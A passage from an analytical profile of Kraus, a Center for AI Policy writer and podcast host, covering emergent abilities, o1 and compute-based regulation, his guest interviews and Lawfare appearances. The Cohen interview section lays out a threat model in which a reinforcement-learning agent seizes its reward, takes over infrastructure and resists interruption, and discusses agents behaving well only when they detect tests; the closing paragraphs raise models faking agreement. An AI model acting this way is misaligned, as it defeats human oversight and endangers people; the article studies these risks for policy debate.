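The explainer gives several examples from AI. As developers increase a model's size, training data and computing power, it may fairly quickly become able to learn a new task from its prompt, or to solve a problem in several steps when a user encourages it to reason. Other changes happen during a single training run. A model may at first solve only the problems it has seen and later find a general method, a shift that researchers call "grokking". AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, rapidly began to give weight to king safety after 32,000 training steps.

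A model's abilities can surprise its makers because programmers do not enter facts or rules of grammar by hand. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and new technology, explains in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that a neural network starts as a mathematical function full of random numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts during training.

The main objection is that the suddenness may come from the way researchers keep score. TDWI's *Emergent Behavior in AI* (2026) describes the dispute and calls it unresolved. A simple calculation shows how the effect could arise. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and an error in one step does not affect the others. Then:

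chance of completing the task = (chance of getting each step right)¹⁰

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who counts only finished tasks will see almost no progress while the model improves from 50% to 70%, and then a sharp jump, even though marking each step would show steady progress throughout.

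Defenders of emergence can reply that the finished task is often what matters. Someone using a model for an attack needs every step to work, and researchers can treat the steady curve as a warning only if they knew beforehand which steps to measure. TDWI adds that several abilities of language models surprised their builders, and that assuming such surprises are over would be optimistic. It recommends testing systems directly instead of relying on their specifications or benchmark scores.

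The objection weakens the comparison with boiling water more than it weakens the advice to policymakers, because abilities that arrive gradually can still be new. The advice was to assume that more advanced systems would have new kinds of abilities, including dangerous ones mostly absent from the best systems of the day. The explainer's evidence of progress, from GPT-1's extremely basic answers in 2018 to GPT-4's translations and code, spans years and a huge increase in size, so it does not fit the definition of a sudden change after a small one. If progress is smooth when researchers measure it well, regulators could even benefit by setting a warning level below the dangerous one.

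The word "dangerous" has less support. The AI examples include chess, translation, jokes and medical diagnosis. Only the comparisons, to a fire and to a colony of carpenter ants that destroys a house, involve harm.

### Unhobbling and limits on compute

Kraus's second article on progress, the Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress* (2024), moves from OpenAI's release of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, to a demand on Congress. Kraus opened with the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. OpenAI's best model of 2022 had scored around the 40th percentile and its best of 2023 around the 88th. Kraus estimated from o1's share of correct answers that it would reach the 98th or 99th.

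The last step, to o1, is larger than it looks because percentiles are compressed near the top. About 60% of candidates did better than the 2022 model and about 12% did better than its successor, but only 1 or 2% would beat o1. An exam score is a narrow measure, but Kraus added that o1 had also made sizable gains in mathematics, physics and programming.

He then explained why he expected the pace to last. Companies were building huge data centres, researchers kept finding more efficient ways to train models, and engineers were learning to improve models after the main training phase. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had called this last kind of improvement "unhobbling" in June 2024. Aschenbrenner thought chatbots had strong raw abilities but had to answer hard problems immediately, while people can spend a long time on them. He predicted that giving chatbots time to work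 through a problem would remove this limitation.

OpenAI did this with o1 in two ways. It used extra compute to train the model to reason out loud, and more compute to let it reason for longer when answering a question. Performance improved steadily with both. The word "unhobbling" fits the longer reasoning better, since it only gives an existing model more time. The extra training may add new abilities as well as release existing ones.

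Kraus turned to advocacy in the final paragraph, where he wrote that new capabilities came "hand-in-hand with escalating safety hazards" and that Congress must redouble its efforts to pass safety legislation. He didn't name any hazards or bills. The evidence supports his explanation of AI progress much better than his demand for legislation, which depends on the same unstated step as the last newsletter.

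His article also had a more specific implication for policy, which he did not discuss. Many proposed rules identify dangerous models by the compute used to train them. The California bill SB 1047 was to cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's executive order, according to MultiState's *California's Focus on AI Development*. *An Extraordinary Alien*, from the policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, presents o1 as a challenge to this whole approach. Six days after publishing Kraus's article, CAIP nevertheless urged California's governor to sign SB 1047.

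Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 10²⁵ to teach it to reason. The total, 9 × 10²⁵, is below the limit. If the developer then lets the model think a hundred times longer about each question, its answers may become better than those of a rival that was trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and replies immediately. A rule based only on training compute would still cover only the rival. Customers could also add thinking time long after any official had checked the model.

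A training limit still has a practical advantage, because a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, while a test of abilities can't be run until there is a model to test. Hardware also still matters after o1. CSET (2024) expected developers to combine massive investment in training with heavy, continuous spending on running the models. The chip registry that CAIP had proposed in 2023 could record the hardware used for both. CAIP had also proposed using exam scores as a trigger for licensing, which would catch some models that a compute limit missed. After o1, though, a regulator using that trigger would have to decide how long the model may reason during the exam.

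## The podcast and his later broadcasts at Lawfare

Kraus also hosted the Center for AI Policy Podcast, where he interviewed people who study AI progress or want to regulate it. The podcast began in early 2024 and ran for 17 numbered episodes, the last on June 7, 2025, as CAIP was closing. The final six lasted from 36 to 81 minutes, according to CAIP's episode archive. CAIP posted transcripts, made using AI with human oversight, and links to the papers, laws and news stories that came up.

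The Center for AI Policy's *Sitemap* lists two of its own leaders, Thomas Larsen and Jason Green-Lowe, among the podcast's guests for 2024. Most guests came from outside the organisation, including the journalist Kelsey Piper, who discussed the exit documents OpenAI gave to departing staff, and the law professor Ellen Goodman, who discussed holding AI companies to account. In *Sam Hammond on Modernizing Government for the AI Era* (2024), Hammond, an economist from the Foundation for American Innovation, discussed why AI creates a need to modernise government. Another economist, Anton Korinek, told Kraus that some students doubted the point of a long degree because AI might soon outperform them at everything they had learned. Korinek said he couldn't "contradict them with conviction", according to the Center for AI Policy transcript.

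### Two episodes on forecasting

Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, appeared on the podcast in May 2024 to discuss the 2023 survey. Her post *Center for AI Policy, on AI risk and listening to AI researchers* says they discussed why she considers AI an existential risk and how much weight researchers' opinions deserve. The survey's 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI venues. Together they gave at least a 50% chance that AI would reach several milestones by 2028, according to the abstract quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey*. London Futurists, another podcast that interviewed Grace, reported that the expected wait for human-level AI had fallen by one to five decades since the 2022 survey.

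That range is wide because the survey asked the question in two ways. The researchers as a group gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey's forecast. For machines that could do every *occupation*, they gave 2116, 48 years earlier than in the previous forecast. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. Wording alone seems to have moved the forecast by 69 years, which is a good reason not to rely on either date. The change between surveys is better evidence, since both answers moved in the same direction. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* described those results as coming soon.

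Two weeks after Grace's episode, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explained what drives AI progress. The Center for AI Policy's *Tamay Besiroglu on the Trends Driving Past and Future AI Progress* (2024) lists better algorithms, more hardware, the supply of data and economic incentives. Kraus made many of the same points when he explained AI progress in the last newsletter a year later.

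### Michael Cohen on agents that seize their own reward

On September 6, 2024, Kraus interviewed Michael K. Cohen, a postdoctoral researcher at UC Berkeley who studies how people could keep control of AI agents capable of escaping it. Much of the Center for AI Policy transcript concerns the difference between two ways of training a machine. An imitation learner copies what people do, while a reinforcement learner receives a numerical reward that measures how well things are going and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

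Cohen thinks advanced reinforcement learners could be lethal, and he set out the assumptions behind this view. He assumed that the agent can form and test hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person, and that it gathers information whenever doing so is worth the effort. He also assumed that it does not rule out in advance that it could get a high reward by tampering with the process that delivers the reward, and that experimenting with this has no extreme downside. If such an agent could also take over human infrastructure, Cohen concluded, it would probably do so and set its reward to the maximum. Its main incentive would then be to prevent anyone from interrupting. It could always reduce the chance of interruption further by using more energy, but never to zero. Cohen expects that human extinction would be a likely side effect.

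A simple case shows why the agent would not stop at "safe enough". If the chance of interruption is the same every year, then:

expected years of full reward = 1 ÷ yearly chance of interruption

At a 1% chance the agent can expect about 100 years of full reward, and at 0.1% about 1,000. An agent that cared only about the coming year would gain almost nothing from the same effort, because its chance of getting through the year would rise only from 99% to 99.9%.

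Kraus saw that the argument depends on the agent looking far ahead, and asked whether a reinforcement learner could work without such unbounded ambitions. Cohen described his own design, Boxed Myopic AI. The agent works with one person in a sealed room and pursues only the reward it gets during the current session. The person must press a button to leave, which ends the session before the door opens, so nothing the agent does to the outside world can affect that reward. "So can we just build that?" Kraus asked. Cohen said yes, but added that an agent shut in a room would be inconvenient for some uses because it could not interact quickly with the economy. Kraus replied that, without outside intervention, any business would by default face pressure to build AI without this constraint, which supplied a reason for regulation that Cohen's theory lacked.

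Kraus made less progress with the assumption about tampering. He applied it to people, saying that you can't be certain that altering your eyeballs to see pleasant things would be bad for you. Cohen answered that the assumption is much less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they chose. Kraus asked why machines would differ. Cohen said that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain the human case, but that the purpose of a reinforcement learning algorithm is to make an agent maximise reward.

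Even so, a trained system may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward during training, which is the goal misgeneralization that Kraus had described on his student group's website. Such a system could still be dangerous, but it would not necessarily try to seize its reward. Kraus went on to the next assumption without raising this possibility.

Kraus pressed harder on imitation, which Cohen considers much safer. He suggested that a model might need to know a great deal about 1946 to predict the next word of a news article from that year, so learning to imitate people could make it more capable than they are. Cohen agreed that the model's internal abilities might go well beyond a human's, but said its output would still be about as effective as the writer's. He also granted that someone might unlock those abilities by retraining the model towards another goal. This is awkward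 for his policy, which would exempt pure imitators, because a developer could legally build a model that needs only some retraining to become a banned one.

Cohen called the chatbots of the time an "unholy hybrid". They were technically reinforcement learners, because companies had trained them on human feedback, but their strength came from imitating text. Six days after the recording, OpenAI released o1, which it had used reinforcement learning to train to reason, so the reassuring part of Cohen's answer was soon out of date.

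Cohen was also unimpressed by the main idea of OpenAI's superalignment team, which was to have weaker AI systems supervise slightly stronger ones in a long chain. If the systems are reinforcement learners, he argued, the strongest could take control of the rewards and give every supervisor the maximum. The supervisors could allow this just by doing nothing, without an elaborate conspiracy.

### A ban, and how to draw its boundary

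Cohen and four co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had proposed a response to this worry in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. The proposal concerns "long-term planning agents", algorithms designed to prefer whichever plan better serves a goal over a long period. Cohen told Kraus that the law should forbid developers from building such agents above a certain level of ability until someone finds a way to verify that they are safe. He accepted that some would be harmless or even "magnificent", but said nobody knows how to make one that could escape human control but would choose not to.

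Kraus asked whether testers could trick an agent into believing it could escape. Cohen thought this would work until an agent recognised the trick. An agent that knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well, because passing gets it released. Researchers might therefore publish hundreds of papers showing that the method works without learning anything about the first system able to recognise a test.

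Kraus then said that people might support a ban on a model that threatened their families but would worry about losing the models that help them. Cohen admitted that a ban would cover some harmless systems. He said better research could reduce the number, but society couldn't wait for it. He suggested a list of dangerous capabilities, with compute as a crude proxy, but gave the compute limit only as "10 to the 20 something" operations, or perhaps "10 to the 30 something". Legislators would need an exact number, because moving the limit from SB 1047's 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ would let developers use ten thousand times as much compute before the ban applied.

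When Kraus asked about smaller steps, Cohen mentioned export controls on hardware and more transparency about companies' safety tests. He thought a full ban might need more careful academic debate first, but he had a low opinion of the debate so far. Kraus put two objections to him, that dangerous agents may be very far off and that nobody would be foolish enough to build one. Cohen answered neither, and Kraus didn't return to them. Cohen said instead that academics tend to dismiss the subject as speculation, or say they are more worried about something else without explaining why dangerous agents are not worrying.

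Kraus and Cohen ended with SB 1047, the California bill. When Cohen summarised it as covering half a billion dollars in damage or mass casualties, Kraus added details such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that an AI commits autonomously. Cohen argued that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz would have little to lose from the bill unless its companies might cause such harm. This inference is weak because a firm can also oppose a law over the cost of compliance or the risk of lawsuits it would eventually win. Cohen acknowledged that a company might face penalties without any disaster. Kraus did not challenge the argument, in the same month that CAIP urged the governor to sign the bill.

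Cohen was fairer to academics who feared losing access to the open models they use for research. He acknowledged that open models benefit research but compared releasing a truly dangerous one to releasing a pathogen so that scientists could study it in the wild. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the bill by the time the episode came out on October 22.

### Nick Whitaker on growth and the American lead

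The next guest, Nick Whitaker, was more hopeful. Kraus introduced him as a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, and chief operating officer of an AI investment fund. According to the Center for AI Policy transcript, Whitaker argued that growth at the technological frontier depends on new ideas, which have so far come from people, so an AI that could find and apply new ideas might become the largest single source of growth. He did not estimate how much growth to expect, and Kraus did not ask him to.

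Kraus asked what would happen if the United States stayed ahead until it built AGI. Whitaker replied that the leading country could set the terms on which others used the technology, and would have more time to make it safe. Kraus objected that the lead over China might be a year or only months, while AI was beginning to speed up its own development. He cited Amazon's statement that its coding agent had saved 4,500 years of developers' work, and Google's use of AI to design chips. He thought it could be very destabilising if AI squeezed the changes since 1800 into a few years.

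Whitaker answered that the leading companies and most of the talent were American, but the advantage would last only if the companies could stop others from stealing their models. As he recalled, Google DeepMind had rated its own security below the second level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which would leave it open to ordinary hacker groups. He wanted better security to be the top priority for the coming year.

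Whitaker also thought the United States could restrain reckless AI projects abroad, as it had used the Stuxnet computer virus against Iran's nuclear programme. Kraus doubted the comparison because only about nine countries have nuclear weapons, while computing gets cheaper every year, developers can distil large models into smaller ones, and one person can pass on an algorithm by word of mouth. Whitaker conceded that the secrets would spread, but argued that AI had one advantage over the nuclear case, because a country with advanced AI could break into foreign data centres and disable them without killing anyone.

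But a government that lost its data centres might well regard this as an act of war, whether or not anyone died, and China can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Kraus turned to the wider question of stability without asking about retaliation. He pointed out that the nuclear age had included several close calls and that AGI might bring many new weapons of mass destruction at once, from engineered diseases to drone swarms. Whitaker agreed that the situation would be precarious and suggested vaccines, missile and drone defences, and giving AGI to existing institutions such as the US military and international courts. Neither had a way to remove the danger, and Kraus brought the conversation back to the present.

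For the time being, Whitaker wanted security rules to become stricter as models became more powerful. A federal standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information would apply to the next generation. Later models would need the protection military contractors give nuclear submarines, then security like the Manhattan Project's, and finally something better, since Soviet spies penetrated that project. He saw no need to restrict the open Llama models available at the time.

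Cohen and Whitaker would both tie rules to capability, but they disagreed about when to act. Whitaker preferred to add requirements as new abilities appeared, so that companies did not bear heavy costs for dangers that might never arrive. Cohen would stop developers before they built an agent able to escape, because waiting to observe that ability could be too late. A gradual approach makes sense for theft, as long as officials can recognise a dangerous model before a spy does. It offers little protection if, as Cohen described, the first convincing evidence is the escape itself. An American lead would help with that only if the leader used the extra time to solve the control problem.

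Kraus also asked about a federal proposal to make companies report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. He estimated that such a cluster would take weeks to reach the training threshold. At full speed it would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, but real training runs are less efficient. Whitaker wanted the government and companies to test models above the training threshold for abilities such as persuasion and military assistance. If a model proved to be a significant military asset, he would forbid its developer to sell its weights, or access to it, to hostile governments. He would also bar staff from publishing the methods behind it or taking them to a hostile state's companies. Kraus asked for these details but did not ask how much the restrictions would hinder ordinary research, which relies on publication.

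### Companions, and who was missing

Kraus gave more of his own opinions when discussing AI companions. He thought therapy apps had "some good promise" as a cheap way to reach many people, though they could go wrong. Artificial boyfriends and girlfriends troubled him more. He called some of this an abrupt departure from the past, because companies were building something "almost like a second species" that could talk, was controlled by an outside party, and might take over roles such as reading a child a bedtime story.

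Whitaker compared the worry to how someone in 1990 might have reacted to internet chat rooms where people could discuss pinball all day. He would leave most choices to consumers and saw no reason for new government action yet, though he would reconsider if people became so addicted that they stopped talking to each other. Kraus accepted that early intervention might be rash and said they should discuss effects instead of policy. This was courteous, but it meant Whitaker never had to say what evidence would justify a rule or how the government would undo an addiction once it had spread.

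Whitaker was at most a mild critic of CAIP's approach, since he supported testing, export controls and strict security for powerful models. Neither he nor Cohen argued, as Will Duffield had against CAIP's draft law, that government permits for AI models would violate free speech. None of the 17 guests worked for a leading AI developer. People on the podcast therefore disagreed most about how to govern a very powerful technology, and much less about whether it would arrive. Kraus returned to that subject in April 2025, in an episode with Gabe Alfour on competing beliefs about superintelligence. Alfour has a background in theoretical computer science, according to Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025). The episode covered loss of control and international treaties.

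### Scaling Laws

While at CAIP, Kraus was also a guest on the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy. The episode, *The Center for AI Policy talks government regulation*, introduced him and Green-Lowe as people who thought society could approach superintelligence more cautiously and methodically. At Lawfare, he joined discussions on its podcast *Scaling Laws*.

In December 2025, Kraus discussed President Trump's new executive order on state AI laws with two of Lawfare's senior editors, Rozenshtein and Frazier, in *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order*. A president cannot repeal state laws by decree, so the order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. It also threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding and called for a bill that would replace state rules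 with a national framework.

The discussion also covered the split it had exposed among Republicans, between allies of Silicon Valley and populists in Trump's movement. Another subject was the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China, which came up eleven months after Kraus had asked how much money the government needed to stop chip smuggling.

States have kept legislating since the order, and Illinois enacted its frontier AI law in July 2026. Congress could still give the administration much of the preemption it wanted by passing the Great American AI Act.

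Kraus returned to *Scaling Laws* in January 2026 to discuss the constitution that Anthropic had just published for Claude. The document describes how Claude should behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. An earlier version listed separate principles, while the new one mostly explains the reasons for them and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When its aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

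Cohen had told Kraus that nobody knew how to build a capable long-term planner that would turn down a chance to escape. In its constitution, Anthropic asks the model for roughly that restraint and gives it reasons to agree. Anthropic would still have to test whether a model agrees, and a model that recognised the test could give the right answers without agreeing.
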